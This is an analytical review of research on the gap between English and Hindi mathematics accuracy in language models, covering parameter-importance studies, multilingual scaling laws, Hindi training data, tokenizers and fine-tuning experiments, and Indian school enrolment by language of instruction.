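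Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, tested three small models on the same 200 GSM8K problems in English and Hindi:

| Model | English | Hindi | Gap, points | Share of English accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.0% | 14.5% | 19.5 | 43% |
| Qwen3 4B | 73.5% | 38.5% | 35.0 | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.5% | 41.5% | 35.0 | 54% |

The gap between English and Hindi accuracy is 19.5 points for the smaller Llama and 35 points for the larger one. Relative to English, however, the larger model does better in Hindi: its Hindi accuracy is 54% of its English accuracy, compared with 43% for the smaller model. The smaller model has a narrower gap because its English accuracy is low.

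Together with the result for Llama-3.1-405B, this suggests that the gap in points first widens and then narrows as models grow. Very small models fail in both languages. Somewhat larger ones get good at English problems first, and the gap closes only when models are large enough that their English scores have little room left to rise and their Hindi scores catch up. Studies that test different ranges of model size can therefore reach opposite conclusions about its effect.

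Qwen3 4B has the same gap between English and Hindi as Llama 3.1 8B, a model twice its size. In German, Qwen3 4B lost 5 points compared with English, while Llama 3.1 8B lost 18. Size cannot explain why the larger model lost more in German.

The Hindi score of 41.5% for Llama 3.1 8B is nearly 20 points lower than the 61.3% on GSM8K-Hi. At least four differences between the tests could have contributed:

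- **Scoring.** The main score required the answer in a set phrase. A more flexible rule, which searched the response for a number, raised the model's Hindi score to 49.0% and its English score only to 77.5%. On that basis the gap is 28.5 points, not 35. The flexible rule can also pick out the wrong number, which may be why it cut Qwen3 4B's German score from 68.5% to 40.0%.
- **Response length.** The team allowed 150 tokens in English and 300 in Hindi. Doubling the limit would make up for the extra Hindi tokens with a tokenizer like GPT-4o's, but not with an older one like GPT-4's.
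- **Translation.** An open translation model called NLLB produced the Hindi problems, and the team inspected about a tenth of its translations by hand. People checked every problem in GSM8K-Hi.
- **Sample.** With 200 problems, a score of 49% could reflect a true accuracy of anything from about 42% to 56%. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to account for the rest of the difference.

One of the paper's own examples has a translation error. Mary spends 50 dollars on a 12-dollar chicken meal, five packets of milk, four apples and some boxes of pizza at 8.50 dollars each. In the Hindi version, the five packets cost 3 dollars in total and the four apples 1.50, which would leave 33.50 dollars for pizza, or 3.94 boxes. The expected answer is two boxes, which is right only if *each* packet costs 3 dollars and *each* apple 1.50.

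### Parameters that matter most for mathematics

The main aim of Shomali and colleagues was to find out whether a model uses the same parameters for mathematics in different languages. They gave each parameter an importance score. Within a layer, a parameter (or weight) multiplies one of the incoming numbers, so its effect depends on both its own size and the size of that number. The score for weight *W* with input *X* is

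*S* = Σ |*W*| × ‖*X*‖,

where ‖*X*‖ is the overall strength of the input across the tokens of one example, and Σ means adding up the results for all the examples. A weight of −2 with an input strength of 3 adds 6 to its score.

The researchers calculated these scores once with mathematics problems and once with other text, such as reading-comprehension passages. In each layer they took the top fraction of weights for mathematics, say the top 1%, and excluded any that were also in the top fraction for other text. They called the remaining weights "math-specific". In all three models, English had the most math-specific weights and Hindi the fewest, with German and French in between. This order roughly matches the models' accuracy in each language.

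The lower count for Hindi means that mathematics problems and other text share more of their top-ranked weights in Hindi than in English, perhaps because more of those weights are used to process the language itself. It does not show that less of the model is devoted to mathematics in Hindi, because the method selects the same number of weights in both languages. In a layer with 1,000 weights, for example, the top 1% is always 10. If 4 of the 10 for English mathematics are also in the top 10 for other English text, 6 are left. If the overlap in Hindi is 7, only 3 are left.

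To compare languages, the team used the Jaccard coefficient, which divides the number of parameters two sets share by the number that appear in either. A difference in size between the sets limits how high the coefficient can be. If English has 100 math-specific parameters, including all 40 of Hindi's, the overlap is 40 ÷ 100 = 0.4. If German has 60, also including all of Hindi's, the overlap is 40 ÷ 60 = 0.67. Hindi would seem much closer to German than to English, even though both include all of its parameters.

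In most layers, Hindi overlapped less with English than with German or French. Shomali and colleagues give the unequal sizes of the sets as a possible reason. They also suggest that the model may have a region shared by languages other than English. Dividing the overlap by the size of the smaller set would remove the limit that unequal sizes put on it and help to decide between these explanations.

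The overlap was highest in the middle layers, where it was well above the roughly 0.005 that random selection would produce for the top 1%. Some excess is expected because each weight's score depends partly on its size, which is the same in every language. Still, the pattern fits the common view that the first and last layers deal more with the particular language and the middle layers more with the content.

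To check that the parameters matter, the researchers set them to zero, which they call pruning. With a threshold of 0.1%, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 76.5% to about 26% in English and from 41.5% to about 15% in Hindi. Its reading-comprehension scores fell by only 3% and 5% of their original values. The method therefore finds parameters that mathematics depends on, in Hindi as much as in English. Removing the English set and testing the model in Hindi would be more informative.

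In one case, pruning about 16,000 parameters from Qwen3 4B raised its English score from 73.5% to almost 88%. Under the flexible scoring rule, it rose only from 81.5% to about 85%. The main changes were that the pruned model wrote shorter solutions and followed the required format more closely.

Another experiment strengthened the parameters in Llama 3.2 1B by multiplying them by 1.1. The best result in Hindi was a gain of 0.7 points, or between one and two problems out of 200. In one German example counted as a success, the model worked out guesses of 80, 100 and 120, then wrongly gave their average as 80, which happened to be the expected answer.

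These findings do not support model size as the cause of the language gap. Llama 3.1 8B has the same 8 billion parameters whether a pupil asks in English or Hindi. Fewer of those parameters are math-specific for Hindi, but the link between that smaller number and lower accuracy is a correlation within one model, based on four languages. Too little Hindi training could cause both.

### How much room another language takes

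Size could still matter if languages have to share a model's limited capacity. Adding languages can make a model worse at the ones it already has, which researchers call the curse of multilinguality. They study it with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs. These formulas use a model's size and training data to predict its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text.

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, carried out 774 training runs with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. For the effect of adding languages, they use this formula:

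*L* = *L*∞ + *A* × *K*^φ ÷ *N*^α + *B* × *K*^ψ ÷ *D*^β

*K* is the number of languages, *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the amount of training text in the language tested. *L*∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The middle term is the loss from limited model size, and the last is the loss from limited data.

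The team found φ = 0.11, so the size term grows slowly as languages are added. It also found ψ = −0.04, so each language needs slightly less text of its own, because the model learns something useful from the others. To support four times as many languages without getting worse at any, a model would need to be 1.4 times as large and have 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32% less per language.

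If the same relationship held over a wider range, going from one language to a hundred would require a model only about three times as large. Llama-3.1-405B is about 50 times as large as the 8-billion version and still had a gap of around 10 points. The threefold estimate is based on loss and the gap on accuracy in mathematics, so they are not directly comparable, but competition between languages for space in the model looks too weak to be the main cause of a gap that size.

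Larger models also help less when text is scarce. When Longpre and colleagues trained models on Hindi alone, the gains from scaling up shrank as the models repeated the same text many times.

Mixture-of-experts models can accommodate more languages with little extra computation per token. Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, trained small models on 12 or 200 languages and compared their loss on the same 12, with equal amounts of text in each. Adding the other 188 languages raised the loss by 0.080 in models without separate experts and by 0.014 in models with 32, an 83% smaller increase. The extra experts increased the number of stored parameters but barely changed the number used for each token.

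An unchanged average can hide declines in particular languages. When Dag and colleagues expanded a model from 50 languages to 200, it took 1.92 times the original computing power to bring the average loss on the first 50 back to its earlier level, and 32 of those 50 still had higher loss than before. Restoring all 50 took 2.32 times the original computing power. A developer who reports only a multilingual average could therefore have made a model worse at Hindi without anyone noticing.

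These laws describe models whose developers try to balance the languages. Longpre and colleagues assumed equal amounts of text in every language for the formula above. Commercial developers don't do this. For example, only 8% of the text used to train Llama 3 was in languages other than English.

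## Training data as an explanation, and training on Hindi mathematics

Developers take most of their training text from the web, and very little of the web is in Hindi. *Chitrakshara* (Khan, Faraz and colleagues, 2026) puts Hindi at about 0.2% of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use, and English at about 46%. That is about 230 English pages for every Hindi one. The organisation behind the archive acknowledges that its data "has always been biased towards English content".

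These percentages are only a rough guide to how much Hindi text exists. According to a note accompanying Common Crawl's statistics on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, software identifies the main language of each page but processes only ordinary HTML web pages. It skips PDFs, the format in which NCERT puts its textbooks online.

The imbalance is larger still in filtered collections. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* gives over 14 trillion words for FineWeb, a collection of English web text, and 11.17 billion Hindi words for its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb2. The ratio is about 1,250 to 1. (The English figure may be in tokens, since *BhashaKritika* (2025) puts large English collections at 5 to 15 trillion tokens. The ratio would still be close to a thousand to one.)

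Few developers say how much Hindi they used. NVIDIA is an exception. Joshi, Singla and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Multilingual LLMs to Low-Resource Languages using Continued Pre-training and Synthetic Corpus*, report that 20 billion of the 8 trillion tokens used to train the company's Nemotron-4 models were Hindi, or 0.25%. A developer who wants more Hindi has to look beyond the web. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025) describes an Indian model trained on 5 trillion tokens, of which 1.52 trillion were Hindi, partly from scanned books and government-funded translations. (The paper calls this 25%, but it is 30%.)

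Mathematics written in Hindi is even rarer. In 2024 Anand and colleagues knew of only one public collection of Hindi mathematics questions, the 2,336 one-step problems of HAWP. Khan and colleagues gathered illustrated web pages in 11 Indian languages, and about half of the pages were in Hindi. Of all the pages, 76% came from news sites and 3% from education sites. For Bengali, *GANITLLM* (Roy Dipta, Mahbub and Najjar, 2026) lists public collections with about 1.5 million mathematics problems, but people wrote fewer than 14,000 of these in Bengali. Nearly all the rest were translations, most of them by machine.

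Hindi has little training text, and many models do worse in Hindi, but this correlation could have other explanations. Languages with little text online also tend to have poorer translations of the test problems and tokenizers that suit them less well.

### How much the tokenizer matters

Developers have reduced the number of extra tokens that Hindi needs compared with English, as Google's recent Gemma 4 models show. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* translated 172 million English documents into Hindi, and the translations used 1.26 times as many Gemma 4 tokens as the originals.

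A worked solution that takes 300 tokens in English would take about 380 in Hindi, compared with more than 1,400 with GPT-4's older tokenizer. The wait and the cost rise roughly in proportion to the number of tokens.

Hindi typed in Latin letters took 1.44 Gemma 4 tokens for each English token, more than Hindi in its own script. One reason may be that Hindi has no standard spelling in Latin letters. *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation* (2026) gives the example of the word for "thank you", which people spell *dhanyawad* or *dhanyavad*, among other ways.

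Extra tokens clearly cost money, but there is less evidence that they cause wrong answers. Gemma 4 needs 2.93 tokens in Odia, a language of eastern India, for every English token, and only 1.22 in Bengali. Yet the strongest models' scores on 500 translated competition problems varied by only about three points across twelve Indian languages.

A comparison of two small models similarly suggests that an efficient tokenizer is not enough to make a model good at mathematics in Hindi. Joshi and colleagues found that Meta's Llama splits Hindi words into more pieces than NVIDIA's Nemotron-Mini-4B, with 2.64 tokens per word against 1.7. Yet Llama-3.2-3B, the smaller model, solved 40.1% of the problems in GSM8K-Hi, while Nemotron-Mini-4B solved 32.2%.

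### The same model with more Hindi

The best way to test the training-data explanation is to change the data and keep the model's size fixed. Joshi and colleagues came close to this when they continued pre-training Nemotron-Mini-4B on 400 billion tokens, half Hindi and half English. The Hindi material came from about 40 billion tokens of real text and 60 billion of machine translation. The team also added a copy of all this text in Latin letters, which brought the Hindi total to 220 billion.

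Kamath and colleagues later tested both models on GSM8K-Hi. The original solved 32.2% of the problems and the Hindi version 47.3%, a gain of about 200 problems out of 1,319. Both models have the same number of parameters, so size cannot explain the gain.

The new version was also trained on 200 billion more tokens of English, so Hindi text is not the only difference between the models. But its English scores mostly fell, which suggests that the extra training did not simply make it a better model overall. Its score on the English knowledge test MMLU fell from 58.6% to 56.4%. Of the five other English tests with scores for both versions before fine-tuning, it scored lower on four and gained a tenth of a point on the fifth. None of these tests was in mathematics, so the change in the language gap on GSM8K is unknown, but the gap very probably narrowed.

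The two models also had different training after pre-training. Later training for the Hindi version included 60,000 translated examples that taught it which of two responses people would prefer. To separate the effects of pre-training and later training, Joshi and colleagues gave both models identical later training, all in English, and had GPT-4 grade their answers to open-ended Hindi questions from 1 to 5. The original averaged 1.92, and the version with more Hindi pre-training averaged 3.81. Adding Hindi examples to the original's later training raised its average to 2.73 at best.

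This suggests that a developer cannot make up for a lack of Hindi in pre-training by adding a modest number of Hindi examples at the end of training. But few of the graded questions were mathematical, and nobody has reported the same comparison on GSM8K-Hi.

Comparing Sarvam-M with Mistral-Small-3.2 gives weaker evidence for the training-data explanation. Both models have 24 billion parameters, and with extended reasoning switched off, Sarvam-M solved 82.3% of GSM8K-Hi and Mistral-Small-3.2 solved 77.6%, a difference of about 63 problems. Sarvam AI built Sarvam-M by further training an earlier release, Mistral Small 3.1, so the scores do not show the same model before and after that training. Kamath and colleagues do not describe how either model was trained, and the difference could come from Hindi text, extra practice in mathematics or better training in following instructions.

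### How much text, and of what kind

The strongest evidence comes from NVIDIA and the Indian research group AI4Bharat, in the October 2026 paper that introduced their translated training text. In its main experiment, the team continued the pre-training of a Nemotron Nano model on 100 billion tokens, 45 billion of them in Indian languages. They varied the source of the Indian-language text and kept the other 55 billion tokens, which included English text, code and mathematics, the same. These are the average scores on GSM8K translated into Indian languages:

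| Indian-language text added | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 40.4% |
| Existing public collections | 67.7% |
| Public web text and the new translations | 75.7% |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison, because both models were the same size and were trained on the same amount of Indian-language text. The new translations probably contain much more mathematics than the older collections, since about 12% of the English documents the team chose to translate came from mathematical web pages and textbooks. The extra mathematics may be why the gain was 8 points on GSM8K but only 1 to 3 points on three other tests.

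Most of the improvement had already come from the existing collections, which are largely web pages and translated Wikipedia articles. Ordinary text in a language seems to help a model considerably with mathematics in that language.

The starting model is a less fair comparison, because the others had also read 55 billion more tokens of English, code and mathematics. A second experiment helps here. It used 200 billion tokens and varied the share in Indian languages:

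| Share in Indian languages | GSM8K in Indian languages | Change on English GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.1% | – |
| 10% | 69.5% | −2.4 points |
| 20% | 71.4% | −1.1 points |
| 30% | 72.3% | −0.2 points |

The English changes appear to be relative to the same starting model. If so, the gap between English and the Indian languages narrowed by about 28 points. General improvement in mathematics cannot explain that, since the English scores fell slightly.

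The table also shows rapidly diminishing returns. The first 20 billion tokens in Indian languages came with a gain of 25 points, and the next 40 billion with less than 3. Experiments with single languages had a similar pattern. In Punjabi, adding a pool of 10 billion translated tokens to ordinary web text raised accuracy from 66.7% to 78.2%, while tripling the pool raised it only to 79.8%. Hindi has enough real and translated text to reach such amounts, so its small share of the web need not leave a model with a wide gap between English and Hindi.

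Accuracy probably rose most in Odia. The paper gives the averages in the main experiment with and without Odia, and the difference implies that accuracy in Odia rose from 10% or less to about 75%. The model probably learned to apply what it had already learned from English, because Odia was only one of twelve languages sharing 45 billion tokens and could hardly have taught it grade-school mathematics from scratch. The team also suggests this explanation but says that confirming it would take a separate experiment.

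Hindi probably gained less than the average, because a model that starts with much better Hindi has less to gain from more of it. The paper gives no separate Hindi scores for these experiments, but it reports that a base model of the same family, Nemotron 3 Nano, scored 47.9 out of 100 when translating from English into Hindi and no more than 15.3 for any of the other eleven languages.

The team trained only one model per setting, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance. They also ran these tests before they had finished checking the translated problems. Neither weakness is likely to explain gains of 25 points or more.

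### Teaching a small model with textbook problems

Continued pre-training on billions of tokens takes a lot of compute. Anand and colleagues tried a method that takes less, fine-tuning small models on a few thousand problems with worked solutions. They combined their own textbook problems with English problems from GSM8K and from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and translated everything into Hindi.

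GPT-4 rewrote each solution in six fixed parts: the data given, an analysis of the problem, the theory needed, a plan, the computation and the answer. The researchers had noticed that models often started calculating without first identifying which principle applied, and they hoped that a separate part for the theory would correct this.

They also trained the models on easy problems first and then on medium ones, an approach called curriculum learning, but did not train them on hard problems. In one example from the paper, the task was to find the probability that both children in a family are boys, given that at least one is. WizardMath-7B, an English mathematics model, first answered 100%. After training on easy problems, it correctly set up the division of 1/4 by 3/4 but gave the result as 1/2. After training on medium problems, it gave the right answer, 1/3.

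Finally, they compared training in each language separately with training on both together. WizardMath-7B did best of the small models. These are its scores on the textbook problems, in per cent:

| Training | English (easy / medium / hard) | Hindi (easy / medium / hard) | Language gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64 / 48 / 44 | 61 / 46 / 36 | 3 / 2 / 8 |
| One language only | 73 / 64 / 46 | 69 / 52 / 42 | 4 / 12 / 4 |
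| Both languages | 75 / 66 / 47 | 72 / 57 / 45 | 3 / 9 / 2 |

Training on both English and Hindi gave the best Hindi scores at every difficulty level, but it did not always narrow the gap. On medium problems the gap grew from 2 points to 9, because the English score rose by 18 points and the Hindi score by 11. A Hindi-medium pupil would still prefer the trained model, because it solves more Hindi problems than it did before training.

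Anand and colleagues suggest that a model can use its stronger English to learn from the matching Hindi examples. But the bilingual training set also seems to have contained twice as many examples, because each problem appeared in both languages. The team could have tested whether the larger set was the cause by training another model on the same number of examples in Hindi alone.

Bilingual training did not help every model. Mistral-7B solved 28% of the medium Hindi problems after training in Hindi alone and 26% after training in both languages. LLeMMA-7B did slightly worse on both medium and hard problems after bilingual training.

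### Were the test problems really new?

The researchers appear to have set aside 30% of the textbook problems for testing only after GPT-4 had written variations on the 598 originals. A test problem could therefore be a near-copy of one in the training data.

With a random division, almost every test problem would have had a close relative in the training set. There were about six versions of each easy problem, so a test problem would have no close relative in the training set only if the other five versions were also in the test. The chance of that is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. For medium problems, with about eleven versions each, the chance is practically zero.

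A model can do well on such a test by remembering a very similar problem. The gains on easy and medium problems may therefore be weak evidence of how it would handle a new chapter. The team could have avoided this by dividing the 598 originals before expanding them.

The hard problems are better evidence because the model was not trained on any. Its Hindi score on them rose from 36% to 42% with Hindi training and to 45% with bilingual training. The training and test sets may still have overlapped somewhat, since GPT-4's instructions allowed it to make a variant harder than the original. The test could therefore have included a hard variant of an easy training problem.

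It also matters here whether the team had already fine-tuned the "base" models in English. One passage says so, with all levels mixed together, but elsewhere the paper compares the results with "pre-trained models", which suggests no such fine-tuning. The difference changes what the experiment tests:

- If the base models had the English fine-tuning, the English results compare mixed problems with problems in order of difficulty. They then offer some support for curriculum learning, but the "before training" row is not really an untrained model.
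- If they did not, the gains show only that training on similar problems helps. Nothing in the experiment tests whether the order mattered.

Either way, there is no comparison with ordinary solutions, so the effect of the six-part format is unknown.

### Breaking up large multiplications

Anand and colleagues used a separate method for the simple Hindi problems in HAWP. Small models often made mistakes with large numbers, so the team rewrote the solutions to split one number into hundreds, tens and ones. To multiply 543 by 27, the model would write:

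500 × 27 = 13,500
40 × 27 = 1,080
3 × 27 = 81
13,500 + 1,080 + 81 = 14,661

For division, the solutions split the number to be divided. For example, 968 ÷ 16 becomes 800 ÷ 16 + 160 ÷ 16 + 8 ÷ 16, or 50 + 10 + 0.5 = 60.5.

The method is sensible and a pupil could follow it, but the results hardly support it. Compared with fine-tuning on ordinary solutions, it did not change any of the three models' multiplication scores. All three improved in division, by 8 to 17 points, but the test probably had only about twelve division problems, so each model got one or two more right. LLeMMA-7B also gained almost 10 points in subtraction, which the method does not change, so chance could easily produce differences of this size.

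Even if splitting the numbers worked well, it would probably help as much in English as in Hindi and leave the gap as it was.

### Moving the reasoning out of English

Qwen3 models tend to reason in English when asked a question in Bengali, even when told to use Bengali. Roy Dipta and colleagues tried to change this in GanitLLM, a model named after the word for mathematics in both Bengali and Hindi.

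They used both fine-tuning on problems with solutions written in Bengali and reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at a problem and the training makes the better ones more likely. A program gave each attempt up to two points for a correct answer, one for the right format and one if at least 80% of the reasoning was in Bengali.

These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model on the 250 Bengali problems of MGSM:

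| Training | Accuracy | Bengali characters in the reasoning | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2% | 15% | 943 |
| Fine-tuning only | 74.0% | 87% | 184 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 82.4% | 15% | 844 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 76.8% | 89% | 193 |

Fine-tuning got the model to reason in Bengali, but reinforcement learning alone did not, even though it offered a point for doing so. This is probably because the model almost never reasoned in Bengali before training, so there were hardly any Bengali attempts to reward.

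The most accurate version still reasoned in English. It solved 14 more problems than the version that reasoned in Bengali, but on a second Bengali test its lead was only 2 points. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 28.4% after fine-tuning in Bengali and 17.2% with reinforcement learning alone. Reasoning in Bengali therefore did not lower accuracy by a fixed amount.

A pupil could read the steps of the version that reasons in Bengali, and 193 words is a reasonable length for an explanation. But Roy Dipta and colleagues measured only the final answers and the language, so the steps may contain errors that the scores do not reflect.

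Their study also tests more clearly whether it helps to put easy problems first. When they applied reinforcement learning after fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 77.6% with problems in random order and 76.8% with mostly easy ones first. Starting with mostly easy problems let the model reach its best result in 600 steps instead of 2,300, but did not improve its accuracy. The same may not be true of fine-tuning, but this result is a reason to doubt that the order of problems produced the gains in Anand and colleagues' experiment.

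Roy Dipta and colleagues say it is an open question whether their method would work in other languages. Hindi is a promising candidate because it is related to Bengali and has more text online. The NVIDIA and AI4Bharat team suggests that future training data could include reasoning examples generated directly in Indian languages.

### Indian models in 2026

Models from Indian companies do well at mathematics in Indian languages but do not consistently lead, according to October 2026 results from NVIDIA and AI4Bharat. This suggests that Indian-language training text is not the only thing that matters. The scores below are averages across Indian languages, in per cent. AIME is an American competition for school pupils, and a model got credit for an AIME problem if any of four attempts was right.

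| Model | Developer | MATH-500 | AIME 2026 | JEE mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | Google | 97.8 | 94.4 | 95.9 |
| Sarvam-105B | Sarvam AI | 96.5 | 94.4 | 74.0 |
| Sarvam-30B | Sarvam AI | 95.5 | 90.8 | 70.9 |
| Gnani Evon 30B | Gnani.ai | 92.3 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Alibaba | 92.2 | 79.4 | 68.9 |

Sarvam-30B beat the similarly sized Qwen3-30B on all three tests, as the training-data explanation would predict. But Gemma-4-31B, a general multilingual model, did at least as well as the much larger Sarvam-105B on all three. Sarvam-105B's JEE score is surprisingly low for a model that solved nearly all the competition problems, possibly in part because of problems with its answer format. The developers' training mixtures differ in many other ways, so the table cannot show how much the Indian-language text contributed.

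A high mathematics score also does not mean that a model writes well in Hindi. In a separate test of open-ended conversation in Indian languages, Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the models' responses. For using the right language and script, Sarvam-105B scored 79.7 and Gemma-4-31B scored 75.8. Gnani Evon scored only 25, although it had solved 82% of the JEE mathematics questions. A school that chose a tutor by its mathematics score alone could get one whose explanations its pupils struggle to read.

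## Who studies mathematics in Hindi in Indian schools

India's official figures record the language each school is supposed to teach in. Many children in Hindi-medium schools speak another language at home, and many teachers in English-medium schools teach largely in Hindi. These figures are still the best guide to how many pupils the gap between English and Hindi could affect.

### Where the figure of 105 million comes from

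Anand and colleagues' figure of more than 105 million students fits the 2019–20 national school census, the Unified District Information System for Education Plus (UDISE+). Schools upload the census data themselves. According to NDTV's *UDISE+ Report* (2021), more than 42% of pupils studied in Hindi in 2019–20, 26% in English, 6% in Bengali, 5% in Marathi and 2% in Tamil.

The census counted 264.5 million pupils, including those in pre-primary classes, and 42% of that is 111 million. The lower figure probably leaves out the pre-primary pupils. The Ministry of Education's *Report on Unified District Information System for Education Plus (UDISE+) 2020-21* gives 253.8 million pupils in classes 1 to 12, about 2.8 million more than the year before. That makes about 251 million in 2019–20, and 42% of that is 105 million.

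A search in early December 2026 found no newer national count by medium of instruction. The 2024–25 UDISE+ report has tables by state, sex and type of school, but none by language. Total enrolment was 247.2 million in 2025–26, according to the government's Press Information Bureau. If 42% of those pupils still studied in Hindi, that would be about 104 million. The share may have fallen since 2019–20, but even at 36% it would be about 89 million pupils.

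Kumar and Roy, who tested chatbots on combinatorics problems, write that more than 58% of the population go to school in regional languages, citing only the home page of an education institute. In the 2019–20 census, about 74% of pupils studied in a language other than English, and about 32% in a language other than English or Hindi. Kumar and Roy count Hindi as a regional language, so their claim is true but their figure is too low. They may have got 58% by subtracting the 42% in Hindi-medium schools from 100%, which would wrongly include pupils in English-medium schools.

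### Government and private schools

The balance between government and private schools varies widely among the states where Hindi is the main language. These figures for 2024–25 come from the Ministry of Education's *Student Enrollment in Private and Government Schools* (2025) and appear to leave out privately run schools that receive government aid.

| | Government schools, millions of pupils | Private schools, millions of pupils | Private share of the two |
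|---|---|---|---|
| Bihar | 17.2 | 2.9 | 15% |
| Chhattisgarh | 3.8 | 1.9 | 33% |
| Delhi | 2.5 | 1.9 | 43% |
| Haryana | 2.2 | 3.5 | 61% |
| India | 121.6 | 95.9 | 44% |

*Language and learning in ethnically mixed communities* (Kumar, Somanathan and Vasishth, 2020) reports that 97.3% of the schools run by Bihar's education department taught in Hindi in 2013–14. Most of the others taught in Urdu. If the share is similar today, Bihar's government schools alone have 16 to 17 million Hindi-medium pupils.

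Private schools are harder to classify because some teach in Hindi too. They are also growing. The News Minute's *Why 4 in 10 Indian children go to private schools* reports that private schools without government aid had 35.4% of pupils in 2018–19 and about 40% in 2025–26. They gained about 3 million pupils in 2025–26, while government schools lost about 2.7 million.

English-medium enrolment across India almost doubled between 2008–09 and 2013–14, according to Firstpost's *Statistics show enrolment in English-medium schools has doubled in 5 years*, but it is unclear how many of these children moved from Hindi-medium schools. The share of Hindi-speaking primary pupils in English-medium schools then barely changed, from 18.3% in 2014 to 18.2% in 2018, according to a national household survey reported in The Quint's *Percentage of English Medium Students Rises Between KG to Class 10*.

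The south is very different. The Federal's *Preference of English medium instruction rises in South India except Karnataka* reports that 73.8% of pupils in Telangana were in English-medium schools in 2019–20, and that only 34.8% in Kerala studied in Malayalam, the state's own language. A national average for English-medium schooling is therefore a poor guide to the Hindi-speaking north.

### What the policy asks for, and which examinations are in Hindi

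Under the National Education Policy of 2020, schools should teach in the home or local language "wherever possible" until at least grade 5, and preferably until grade 8 or later. After that, they should keep teaching the language as a subject. The policy covers both government and private schools and includes a promise of good textbooks in home languages.

The phrase "wherever possible" gives schools and states a lot of discretion. The education ministry repeated the wording in a March 2025 reply to the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament. It added that states draw up yearly plans according to their needs, which a central board then approves. ETV Bharat's *NEP Does Not Impose One Language On Any State* (2026) quotes a junior education minister, Jayant Chaudhary, telling the lower house that the policy does not impose any single language, including Hindi.

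Kumar and colleagues point out that the policy uses "mother tongue" and "local language" as if they meant the same thing, but for many disadvantaged children they are different languages. A school in Bihar can follow the policy by teaching in Hindi even if most of its pupils speak another language at home.

Pupils can study mathematics in Hindi until the end of school, since the NCERT textbooks and CBSE board papers come in both Hindi and English. Kumar and Roy list thirteen languages for the JEE, including Hindi, but do not distinguish between its two stages. The harder stage, JEE Advanced, has official Hindi papers.

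English is still the dominant language of Indian universities, according to Kumar and colleagues. So a Hindi-medium pupil who wins a place at an Indian Institute of Technology by taking the entrance exam in Hindi will probably need English soon afterwards.

### Four languages in a village in Bihar

Kumar and colleagues studied a village of about 450 households in Katihar, the most linguistically diverse district in Bihar. Its two government schools teach in Hindi. Of the 224 families with children in grades 2 to 5, only 47 mainly spoke Hindi at home. Another 80 spoke a related language, usually Angika. The rest spoke a tribal language, either Santhali (49 families) or Kurux (48), which belong to different language families from Hindi and from each other.

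In December 2016 the researchers tested 267 of the children on four mazes, which need almost no language, and on mathematics and Hindi, with questions taken from school textbooks. In mathematics, the younger children counted objects, put numbers in order, and added and subtracted. Those in grades 4 and 5 also had questions from grade 3 books, including one multiplication and one division. The average scores were 77% on the mazes, 41% in mathematics and 45% in Hindi.

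The mazes were included to separate the effect of language from that of a child's general ability. Suppose two children both score 80% on the mazes, but one scores 50% in mathematics and the other 35%. The second child's gap between mazes and mathematics is 15 points larger, and something other than skill at puzzles must account for that. This method cannot distinguish the effect of language from that of anything else that affects only schoolwork, such as missing a lot of lessons.

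This table shows how far each group fell below its maze scores, compared with the children who spoke Hindi at home:

| Home language | Mathematics, points | Hindi, points |
|---|---|---|
| Angika and other related languages | −4 | −8 |
| Kurux | −5 | −9 |
| Santhali | −16 | −15 |

Only the Santhali-speaking children's results differ by more than chance would readily explain. These children fell as far behind in mathematics as in Hindi, although sums need much less reading. This may be because they had understood less of the teaching over several years, and so had learned less mathematics by the time of the test.

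Santhali and Kurux are about equally unlike Hindi, so distance from Hindi cannot explain why Santhali speakers did so much worse than Kurux speakers. Parents' education does not easily explain it either. The heads of Santhal households had 2.8 years of schooling on average, more than the 2.2 years among the Oraons, the tribe that speaks Kurux.

Kumar and colleagues think the difference comes from where the families live. Nearly all the Santhals live in two hamlets with few neighbours from other groups. The Oraons share a hamlet where about three in five families speak Hindi or a related language, so their children can pick up Hindi from the neighbours. When the researchers added a measure of each group's isolation to their calculation, the separate effect of speaking Santhali disappeared.

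That explanation is plausible, but the data can hardly test it. The Santhals were by far the most isolated group, so the effect of isolation is difficult to separate from the effect of being Santhal. In mathematics, the estimated effect of isolation has a *p*-value of about 0.09, above the usual limit of 0.05. The results for Kurux speakers are compatible with anything from a 17-point loss in mathematics to a 7-point gain, so the study does not rule out that their home language put them at a disadvantage.

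The researchers conclude that helping children learn Hindi may do more for linguistic minorities than teaching them in their mother tongue. Their practical argument is strong, because a small school that already puts several grades in one room can't teach mathematics in four languages, and splitting the school by language would isolate the Santhals further. But no child in the study had lessons in Santhali or Kurux, so the results can't show which approach works better.

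Kumar and colleagues summarise an experiment in Cameroon in which children who learned in a local language did better in mathematics in the early grades. The advantage had faded by grade 5.

### Hindi-medium and English-medium pupils in Delhi

The gap between a school's official language and what pupils and teachers speak also exists in cities. Tsimpli and Balasubramanian's *Multilingualism and Multiliteracy in primary schools in India* reports on a project that tested 397 fourth-graders in Delhi and 461 in Hyderabad in late 2017. In Delhi, 251 of the pupils were in English-medium schools and 146 in Hindi-medium schools. About half lived in slums.

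The pupils were weak in mathematics, with Delhi averages of 24% in subtraction and 9% in division on tests from the Annual Status of Education Report (ASER), a large survey of basic skills. They averaged 29% on word problems, such as working out from a picture how many boxes were in a stack. The box problem had four possible answers, so if the others did too, guessing would have given 25%.

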